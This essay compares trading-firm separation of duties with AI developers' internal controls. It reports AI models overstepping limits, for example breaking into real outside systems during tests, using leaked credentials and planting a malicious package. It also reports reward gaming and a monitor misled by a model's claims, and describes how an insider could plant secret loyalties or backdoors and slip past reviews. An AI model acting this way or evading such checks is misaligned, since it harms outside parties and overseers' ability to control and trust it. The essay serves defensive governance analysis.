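Collusion is most dangerous when it involves the managers who are supposed to act on test results. According to the auditors' report in IndusInd Bank's *Outcome of the meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the investigations indicated that senior officials had overridden key controls and concealed the wrongful accounting from the board and the auditors. The auditors reported a suspected fraud to the Indian government. In a separate filing, IndusInd Bank (2025) said its board suspected employees with a significant role in accounting and financial reporting.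 Although these are only suspicions, they are a good reason for testers to report directly to the board and to obtain bank and counterparty records without going through the finance department.

Testing is also limited because testers tend to look for frauds they already know about. UBS designed its 2008 review in response to Kerviel. A firm that uses the list of forbidden actions above tests for Kerviel's and Adoboli's methods, and may miss a trader who uses a new one.

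The firm can partly overcome this by testing for the consequences of a fraud instead of the method. For example, comparing each desk's cash payments with its reported results can reveal a hidden futures loss even if nobody anticipated how it would be hidden. This works less well for private contracts that pay nothing for years, and for internal trades like IndusInd's, which may involve no cash entering or leaving the firm.

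A firm can also ask an experienced trader from another desk to spend a week trying to hide a €1 million loss in the test system, and pay him a bonus if he succeeds. He will probably find something that isn't on the tester's list, but he may miss weaknesses that take longer than a week to find. Adoboli had almost three years.

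## Dividing duties in AI model training and deployment

Like a trading firm, an AI developer can ask what one employee could change and then hide before anyone else saw an independent record of it. A trader who hides something is usually hiding a loss, whereas an employee of an AI developer might hide a change to a model or a stolen copy of it.

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of model weights, which are numbers that determine how it behaves. Training sets these numbers. The developer first has the model predict large amounts of text, then gives it tasks and adjusts the weights to make answers with a high score, called a reward, more likely. Evaluation means testing the trained model's abilities and checking it for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Deployment means putting the model into use. A deployed chatbot also receives a system prompt, written instructions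 that come before each conversation. Editing the prompt can change the chatbot's behaviour within minutes, without any training.

### What one insider could do

Someone who can both change a model and approve the change could give it a hidden behaviour. They might train a coding assistant to leave a weakness in software it writes for one company and to write sound code for everyone else. Someone with access to the weights could take a private copy. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pointed out in a 2025 security report that a thief who runs stolen weights on their own computers escapes the developer's monitoring and safeguards.

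*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes the worst version of this. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems did much of their work, a small group that controlled the systems could stage a coup without them. The paper also describes how a company's leader or a skilled employee could give a model a secret loyalty, training it to behave normally in tests but serve that person when it matters. Once armies and ministries relied on the model, that person would have help inside each of them. The loyalty could also spread to later models, because developers use their current models to help build the next ones.

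No such case is publicly known, and the scenario assumes that governments will hand very important work to AI systems they can't fully inspect. A developer who doubts parts of the scenario still has a reason to divide duties, because doing so also protects against smaller abuses, such as a model that quietly recommends one investor's companies, and against honest mistakes in training.

Such mistakes can have broad effects. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks whose scoring it could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor Anthropic's public models went nearly as far. Anthropic ran the experiment itself and the attacks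 were simulated, but the researchers produced these behaviours just by choosing which tasks to train on. Whoever approves tasks and rewards therefore has a great deal of power over the model.

### Which duties conflict

Training and deploying a model involves eight duties: proposing a training change, approving the data and reward signals, running the training, holding the weights, evaluating the model, approving its release, changing the live system and keeping the logs. The live system includes the system prompt and the weights that users reach. The table lists the pairs of duties that one person should not hold together.

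| Duties held by one person | What that person could do |
|---|---|
| Proposing a change and approving data and rewards | Add harmful examples to the training data and pass them |
| Proposing a change and evaluating | Choose tests that avoid the hidden behaviour |
| Proposing a change and approving release | Release a change that nobody else has judged |
| Approving data and rewards and running the training | Approve one set of data and train on another |
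| Running the training and holding the weights | Keep a private copy, or store a different model from the one the training produced |
| Running the training and evaluating | Train the model on the test questions, or test a clean version of it |
| Running the training and approving release | Release a model whose training departed from the approved plan |
| Holding the weights and changing the live system | Replace the approved model with another |
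| Evaluating and approving release | Bury a bad result to meet a deadline |
| Approving release and changing the live system | Approve one's own edit to the system prompt |
| Keeping the logs and any other duty | Misuse the other duty and delete the evidence |

The last row covers seven pairs, so the table rules out 17 of the 28 possible. One person may both propose a change and run the training, because researchers learn by running their own experiments and a developer would lose a lot by stopping them. Trading firms make a similar compromise when they let traders book their own deals but have someone else control the later records.

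Giving one person custody of a model's weights is dangerous even if that person has no other duty, because a thief needs only one copy. Each use of the weights should therefore require two-party control, as releasing cash does in a trading firm.

Four people could cover all eight duties. One would propose changes and train the model, another would evaluate it and change the live system, and a third would approve data and releases and hold the weights. The fourth would keep the logs and could give the second approval for access to the weights. Very few developers of advanced models can therefore claim to be too small to separate these duties.

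### One update, from proposal to release

Suppose a developer's coding model gives up too early on long tasks. A researcher proposes training it on 40,000 new tasks, with a reward for each program that works. He has secretly included 200 tasks that reward the model for leaving a weakness in any program written for a certain bank.

A reviewer who doesn't report to the researcher reads a random sample of the tasks. If she reads 500, she has a 92% chance of seeing at least one of the 200 bad ones, compared with less than 10% if she reads only 20. When she is satisfied, she records a fingerprint of the tasks and the scoring program, which is a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them.

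The training system should accept only files whose fingerprint matches the approved one. If the researcher adds his 200 tasks after the reviewer has finished, the training won't start. If the files match, the training runs, and the system writes the new weights straight to a locked store and records their fingerprint. The researcher can query the new model but can't copy it.

Suppose the reviewer missed the bad tasks, and the evaluators give the model 10,000 requests that resemble ordinary use. If only one ordinary request in 100,000 is about the bank, they have less than a 10% chance of including even one about the bank. They will probably report, accurately, that the model has become better at long tasks.

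The person who approves the release should get this report directly from the evaluators. The approval should specify a fingerprint, because the developer may have dozens of versions that fit a description like "the new coding model". An engineer then switches users to the new model. A program outside the engineer's control compares the live weights and system prompt with the approved versions, and repeats the comparison every hour. Without this check, the engineer could install a different version or add a harmful instruction to the prompt after everyone else had finished their work.

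Each step also leaves an entry in a log that none of these people can edit. If the bank discovers the weakness a year later, the developer can trace it to the 200 tasks and the person who added them. Someone should also check each day's live changes against their approvals, because otherwise the log would be useful only after the damage was done.

If the reviewer and the evaluators recognise every bad example they see, together they have about a 93% chance of catching the researcher. If he could approve his own data, only the evaluators could catch him, and the chance would fall below 10%. A developer therefore can't rely on evaluation to make up for a weak check on the data.

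### How developers guard the weights

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023) called for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy the most advanced models. The company compared this to a vault that needs two people with two keys. It said several industries already use such controls, and cited the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law on financial reporting, as the example from finance. Under the proposed design, nobody has permanent access to critical systems, and an employee who needs temporary access has to ask a coworker and give a business reason. Anthropic said that even new developers without large resources could do this, and that it was implementing the controls itself.

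By May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had divided control over access to its model weights. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections*, named after the third of the company's safety levels, announced more than 100 security controls. According to Anthropic's fuller report, any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expires automatically.

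Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and only one gigabyte can leave each hour, a thief would need about six weeks to copy them out, which gives security staff time to notice the traffic. Anthropic called its limits preliminary, but the idea is good because, unlike two-party control, it still works when two colleagues collude.

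But the 2025 standard had a large gap. It covered only "basic" insiders, defined by Anthropic as people without access to the systems that process the weights. People who had this access, or could request it, counted as "sophisticated" insiders and were out of scope. Until a revision that month, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". A bank that took the same approach would not claim to protect its trading systems from its own traders. People with access still needed a second approval, so they could not take the weights on their own, but Anthropic did not claim that its controls as a whole would stop them.

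Anthropic's policy has changed since then. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi reports that the company's security must now protect against insiders, and that the company recommends the whole industry guard against them, including chief executives. This fits the coup scenario, in which the person at the top is an obvious suspect, but recommending it to the industry is weaker than promising to guard against its own chief executive. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also provides for outside reviewers of the company's risk reports.

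According to Zvi, the policy also names level 4 of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 should stop standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop those hackers' top-priority operations. The levels measure protection against weight theft, so a developer could in principle reach level 5 and still let a researcher approve his own training data.

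Anthropic has restricted access more slowly than its 2023 post might suggest. Its 2023 design called for no standing access, but in August 2026 the company said it had recently reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. The reduction was part of a company-wide effort that moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, so the delay was probably not due to indifference.

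Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic itself. Outside experts have audited parts of its security programme, and the company said their review of the early design produced important suggestions. But Anthropic has published no figures on how the second approval works in practice. Its 2025 report mentions reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some evidently existed. The most useful figure it could publish is the number of access requests that approvers have refused.

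A safeguard can also leave out a whole category of use, as Macquarie's daily comparison did. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on those contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own risk report, but until then an outsider reading its announcements could easily have assumed that the filters covered everything.

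### What other developers have committed to

The industry's shared guidance draws heavily on existing cybersecurity practice. In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, recommends separation of duties and "quorum-based" access, in which two or more administrators must cooperate on a sensitive task. It also recommends accurate records of who can access what, and tools that log employees' actions and detect unusual ones.

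The forum defines separation of duties as preventing any one person or team from carrying out operations that broadly affect the whole system. This limits the damage an insider can do, but training a secret loyalty into a model might take only 200 examples, which few people would consider a broad operation. The forum based its brief on members' published information and discussions with their security experts, and warned that the recommendations may not suit every firm. The brief is therefore not evidence that any particular member follows them.

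*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the commitments in twelve developers' safety policies as of December 2025. All the policies except that of the South Korean company Naver covered the security of model weights.

OpenAI's policy at that point was Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. It requires suitable security controls while developing any model that reaches its "High" capability threshold, and further safeguards during development for a "Critical" one. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the descriptions of how each capability could cause severe harm, and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept those recommendations, so the people who approve a release also answer for the company's revenue. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, then in Version 3.0, sets capability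 levels for misuse, automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend).

Both companies base a model's protection mainly on what it can do. That is sensible for deciding how much to spend on preventing theft, but less suitable for deciding who may change a model, because an insider could plant a hidden loyalty in a fairly weak model that later helps to train a stronger one. METR compared what the companies had written and did not test whether they followed it.

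### Who checks the training

Few people need access to a model's weights, so a developer can tolerate a slow process for approving it. Training changes much more often, and Anthropic's reviewers struggled to keep up. Much of its training uses "environments", which are tasks with rules for scoring the answers. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it paused all changes to the environments in its main training for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat, and returned the flagged ones to training only after fixing them.

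In some cases, automated monitors flagged a flawed environment but human reviewers dismissed the warning as a false alarm. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. It also expects that working more closely with the environments' owners will make its monitoring more precise. The owners' knowledge should help, but Anthropic will repeat the mistake of UBS's Operations Division if reviewers start to dismiss warnings on the strength of an owner's explanation alone.

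Some training runs had also rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic traced the problem to several configuration mistakes, but an insider could probably make similar changes on purpose. It now requires rewards and environments to follow an agreed specification, which should make both accidental and deliberate departures from the training plan less likely.

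The company requires extra reviews of some changes to code that handles weights and security, and it uses Claude to help review routine ones. This saves time, but a malicious insider would try to make his change look routine. The company should therefore also give the full review to a few routine changes chosen at random.

For a time, Anthropic ran a separate check on a representative sample of training data and rewards to see whether they conflicted with its constitution, the document that sets out how its models should behave. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic no longer does this routinely because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later rerun on another sample found nothing either.

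That is a reasonable way to save effort if the existing reviews are good. But a second check would also find nothing new if it had the same blind spots as the first. Anthropic could tell which explanation is right by planting a few harmful examples in the data and seeing which reviews catch them, much as a bank can plant false breaks to test its clerks.

Anthropic's plans for its logs are more ambitious. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This is still a goal, so its present records are presumably incomplete. Anyone who can change the search system will also have to count as a keeper of the logs and hold none of the other seven duties.

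The company has also built a prototype that checks whether the live system's answers come from a specific set of weights. The check resembles the hourly comparison in the coding example and would expose a swapped model. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. They could provide something like a clearing house's statement, as long as they collect the information themselves rather than rely on what employees choose to show them.

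### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Changing a system prompt takes much less skill than training a model. In May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, in a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Someone made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. xAI reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

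xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but said that the change had "circumvented" it. Whoever made the change was apparently able to alter the live system without a real approval from anyone else, as at Two Sigma. xAI did not name the person or explain how the change got past the review. The system may have allowed unreviewed changes, or a reviewer may have waved this one through. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" was responsible, but a chatbot's answer is not evidence of what happened inside the company.

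xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier episode, in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

After the May incident, xAI announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could review every change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

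Of these remedies, only the added checks could stop an unauthorised change before it takes effect. xAI already required a review, so the value of the checks depends on whether the system now blocks unreviewed changes. The monitoring team can only limit the damage. In May users noticed the problem quickly because Grok kept raising the same subject, but a prompt that made it slightly more favourable to one company might have gone unnoticed for months.

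The Decoder confirms that xAI has published the prompts, which gives outsiders a record to examine. But xAI controls both the published copy and the live one, so an insider could change the live prompt without updating the public copy, unless a program or an independent person regularly compares the two.

Two months later, in the US Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), senators asked which of the promised checks the company had put in place and whether it had followed a different process for the May change. The best answer would have been a test in which the system blocked an employee's attempt to make an unreviewed change.

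### What the rules ask of developers

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define which attackers, including insiders, their security should stop. The recommended measures include background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights, and checks of training data for signs of tampering. Signatories also assign responsibility for managing serious risks and for independent assurance of that work. The code is the closest of the current texts to banking rules, but it lets developers decide whether the person who approves training data may also run the training.

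The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with direct access to the committee could report a problem involving the chief executive, which an ordinary employee would find very difficult.

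California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, as METR notes. Among other things, the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. Covering modification is important because a rule against transfer alone would miss an employee who changed a model without taking a copy.

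The law lets each developer choose its own measures and then requires it to follow them, which favors vague promises. A company that promises a second approval for every training change breaks that promise the first time someone skips one, so it is much more likely to be in violation than a company that promises only "appropriate internal controls." Regulators could reduce the advantage of being vague by asking each developer to publish a table of duties showing which pairs no single employee may hold.

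## How the division can fail at AI developers

A published table of duties would show how a developer plans to divide its work, but the banks' divisions also looked sound on paper. Understaffing, staff moves and carelessly granted access gradually weakened them. There is good public evidence that AI developers have had too few reviewers and have given AI agents very broad access, but almost no evidence either way about staff moves.

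### More work than anyone can review

In April 2026, Anthropic began reassigning about 150 product engineers, a move it disclosed that August (Fortune, 2026). Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also moved from model training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had met them by early summer.

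This shows that Anthropic was willing to give up some speed, and suggests that the permanent staff couldn't do the work alone. Some of the results, such as computing clusters that block outgoing traffic by default, will outlast the move, but next month's training tasks will need reviewers again.

The effort also missed the company's own evaluations. In four incidents, Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment let them connect. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that an incident in April had gone unnoticed for about three months and that Anthropic began checking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The letter comes from a critic, but Anthropic's own account supports it. The company had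 generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An AI agent had run the company's first search and missed the relevant transcripts. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. At ten minutes per transcript, that review would have taken about 1,000 human reviewers a year. Developers cannot realistically hire enough people to read everything, so they have to use AI for some of the checking.

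Outside investigators face the same problem and have less time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit examined OpenAI after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

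A careful assessment can also take longer than the time between releases. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security specialists, three weeks after GPT-5.4 Cyber. One of the outside assessments it has since arranged will take six weeks. Developers don't appear to publish how many people evaluate each model or how long they have. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the time available per check in the way that one can for a trading desk's breaks.

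OpenAI has adopted one rule that should still work when it is short of staff. Fortune reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. A shortage of reviewers therefore leads to more pauses, rather than to more unverified explanations as it did at Société Générale. A tired reviewer could still dismiss an alert to keep the work going, so OpenAI should have someone recheck a sample of dismissed alerts.

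### Builders who become testers

The researchers who left model training at Anthropic were useful recruits because they knew how training goes wrong. But they may have reviewed tasks they had written themselves, and those who went back took some knowledge of the safeguards with them. Anthropic has not described any rule about this. There is no public case of a researcher at any developer using such knowledge to get a model past a test, though outsiders would be unlikely to hear of one.

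A researcher could do this without meaning to. Suppose a safety test has 200 questions, a model needs 75% to pass, and its true score is 70%. A researcher who used to run the test remembers 50 of the questions and writes training tasks that resemble them. If the model now gets all 50 right and still gets 70% of the other 150, it scores 77.5% and passes. The developer can prevent this by keeping some questions from everyone who works on training and replacing any that a departing evaluator has seen.

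Keeping people apart doesn't fully solve the problem, because the model may also recognise a test. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* calls this "evaluation awareness" and warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless in tests and act differently once deployed. Trading has no real equivalent. Kerviel had to learn when the bank ran its checks, but the positions he hid could not themselves react to being checked.

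People also move between developers and the organisations that assess them. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI later fired, co-authored a 2025 paper by Apollo Research, now one of OpenAI's outside assessors. Another assessor, Goodfire, reportedly turned down an offer to become part of OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. An assessor who hopes for a job or a sale has the same reason to be agreeable as a clerk who wants to join the trading desk. OpenAI's programme sensibly includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

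### Agents with an employee's permissions

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, for example by editing files and running programs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, METR found that the agents often have permissions comparable to those of human employees, and it knew of no company that strictly required humans to oversee the agents' actions. Some companies have tightened their controls since then.

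Suppose Maya, a researcher, starts an agent under her own account at 17:00 and goes home. At 02:00 the agent changes the program that scores a model's answers, and the log shows Maya's name. She may have asked for the change or given a vague instruction. The agent may instead have followed instructions it found in a file, or made the change to finish its task sooner. As with a shared login, nobody can tell from the log alone who was responsible.

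The developer should therefore treat agents like other programs and give each its own account. It should also count each agent's rights as Maya's, so that she can't have one agent approve another's change, and record who started each agent, which model it runs on and what instructions it received.

Agents can also find credentials that nobody gave them. Anthropic saw Claude Mythos Preview search for users' credentials through low-level access to a computer's processes. In one of the four incidents, Claude Mythos 5 used credentials leaked from an outside system to enter a security company's database. An access review that covers only which employees know a password will miss this, so the reviewer should also search each agent's environment for passwords it could read.

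Older weaknesses also persist. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on protecting internal models, describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. There is no public evidence that developers' employees routinely swap passwords, as staff allegedly did at Punjab National Bank.

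### When a second reviewer is independent

Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic now runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. If Claude both writes and approves a change, the developer needs a reason to treat the approval as an independent check.

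Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main cases from the four incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's statement that its environment was simulated. This is the same mistake a clerk makes by clearing a break on the trader's word.

Anthropic also showed individual pieces of evidence from that incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Because the same model judged the evidence better without the explanation, a developer should first show an AI reviewer the code, the test results and the original request, and add the author's reasoning only after the reviewer has recorded a view.

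Giving the author and reviewer roles to two copies of a model doesn't make them fully independent. They have the same training, so they tend to share blind spots, and a hidden loyalty in one would be present in the other. The developer can measure how much their blind spots overlap by planting 100 faults in a set of code changes. Suppose the author model's own checks miss 20 of them. If the reviewer catches 16 of those 20, only 4% of the faults get through, but if it catches 4, 16% do. The reviewer's score on all 100 faults would not show this difference.

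A human approver isn't automatically better. Someone who has two minutes to review a 1,000-line change will probably read the summary, which may have been written by the model that wrote the change. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, a software vendor. As teams used more AI, the median review took more than five times as long, and the number of changes merged with no review rose by 31%. The data doesn't isolate AI companies, but reviewers there are likely to face similar pressure.

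A reviewer, human or AI, should count as the second party only if it can block the change, sees evidence the author didn't prepare, and catches planted faults that the author misses. The author must also not be able to edit the reviewer's instructions. For copying weights or changing a live model, one of the two parties should always be a person with time to check.

### Where the comparison with trading breaks

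The bank exposed Kerviel's false trades when it called the supposed counterparty. If a model writes weak code for only one bank, the developer has no counterparty to call and no missing cash to explain. Even damage to outsiders may not lead anyone to the developer. Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository and 15 systems installed it, but Anthropic discovered the incident by searching its own transcripts.

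Asking models about their own conduct is about as useful as asking traders about their own trades. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets, apparently because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its pre-release checks had given no warning of such severe behaviour, and an analysis of the models' internal activity provided only weak evidence about the cause.

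Theft is also harder to detect at an AI developer, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original intact, whereas stealing €500,000 leaves a gap in the bank's account. Trading firms have a good safeguard in letting controllers see every record without being able to change any. This works less well for weights, because anyone who can read all of them can copy them.

Strict separation also has greater drawbacks in AI research than in trading. A trader can do the job with access to one desk's systems, whereas a safety researcher may need the most capable model, its training data and a version without safeguards. Denying this access weakens safety research, which is one of the developer's own checks.

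Developers can replace some of the missing evidence. Complete logs let them investigate past events, as Anthropic did when it found the January incident seven months later. Developers can also save checkpoints, copies of the model's weights made during training. In February 2026, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview gaming its rewards, discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. An independent team could use checkpoints to rerun part of the training with the approved data and compare the results.

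Such reruns take a lot of computing power. Suppose an insider interferes on three days of a 60-day training run, and the team reruns ten days chosen at random. The team has a 43% chance of including at least one of the three, using a sixth of the computing power of the original run. The results may also differ slightly for innocent reasons, so the team would need a tolerance, as a product controller does with bond prices. A rerun shows only whether the training followed the approved plan, so it would not reveal the 200 bad tasks in the earlier example if a reviewer had approved them.

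AI developers have better evidence than banks in one respect. Société Générale couldn't test what Kerviel would have done if one email had been different, but Anthropic can do something close to this by restarting a model from the middle of a transcript. In one incident, an internal model stopped its attack after realising the target was real. When Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it continued attacking in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. These reruns are simulations, and a model that recognises one may behave differently than it would in real life.

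### Executives who appoint both sides

All these checks rely on the people in charge wanting them to work. A chief executive usually appoints, directly or indirectly, the people who train models, test them and keep the logs. She could shorten a test, replace an evaluator or order an exception without logging in to a system. Two-party control doesn't help much if both parties depend on her for their jobs.

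There is no public evidence that an AI developer's chief executive has secretly changed a model. A California lawsuit alleges a broader problem at OpenAI, where the state's attorney general describes 80 incidents and a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested these claims, which concern priorities more than secret overrides.

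A board committee can overrule a chief executive, at least formally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends an oversight board for models a company uses internally, plus a separate team to monitor them. This would help only if executives couldn't choose the board's members or control what they learn. In 2012, JPMorgan's managers failed to inform its audit committee adequately.

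Outside assessors can take disputes to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The foundation has a charitable purpose, but it also owns 26% of the company, so it gains financially when the company grows.

External auditors give a committee information that doesn't come from management, but the company often chooses and pays them. Barings' outside auditor passed the Singapore subsidiary's controls even though Leeson controlled both the front and back offices. There is a similar concern about Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant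 business with the companies they assess.

### What became of the September promises

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding independent evaluators and promised them access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly made a similar promise. The case for embedding evaluators is strong. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

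Anthropic has so far gone further. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. Under a separate agreement about the four incidents, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. That agreement initially lasts eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs.

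OpenAI announced four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a good deal:

| Assessor | Scope | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models subvert their developer's controls; six people for four months | Contact with employees whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved requires its involvement |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
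| Transluce | OpenAI's tests of model alignment; six weeks from early December | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, made the same criticism of the whole programme in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

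A clearing house doesn't need a bank's permission to see the bank's trades. If OpenAI decides which models, records and employees an assessor may examine, the assessor can verify what OpenAI shows it but can say much less about the rest. OpenAI does have a reason to limit access, because an assessor with full access could carry its secrets to a rival.

The assessors have won some useful protections. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give the Safety and Security Committee its unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work. Publishing the refusals is particularly valuable because it reveals an executive's interference even when the assessor can't prevent it.

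Control over publication was disputed from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control in early October. Anthropic said this didn't fairly describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

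Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Before announcing its programme, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't settle it. Either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators, so OpenAI should put in writing what they can say without risking their jobs.

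Transluce's published terms give it no power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence decisions. A stronger arrangement would have the board committee hire the evaluators for a fixed term, let them choose their own samples, and publish the reason if the company ended the contract early. Executives could still abandon this arrangement unless a law required them to keep it.

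### Restricting the most sensitive actions

Strict controls have already delayed developers' work. Anthropic paused higher-risk training for several weeks, in addition to its month-long freeze on changes to training tasks. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to work on its Astra models and on cybersecurity, and had to keep many workloads paused until it could move them to safer systems. It moved safety research first, which reduced the disruption to its own checks.

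Suppose a developer has 400 researchers who each make five changes a day. If every change needs a ten-minute review, the developer needs 48 full-time reviewers. If only 40 of the 2,000 daily changes are sensitive enough to need review, one person can review them all. That person is also more likely to read each one properly than a reviewer who has learned that nearly every request is harmless.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* makes a related case for concentrating protection on the riskiest internal models, such as versions without safeguards or versions whose dangerous abilities were deliberately increased. It argues that proposals that ignore the burden on staff will lead to more inaction. The case is persuasive for theft but less so for hidden behaviour, which can spread from a modest model to a stronger one.

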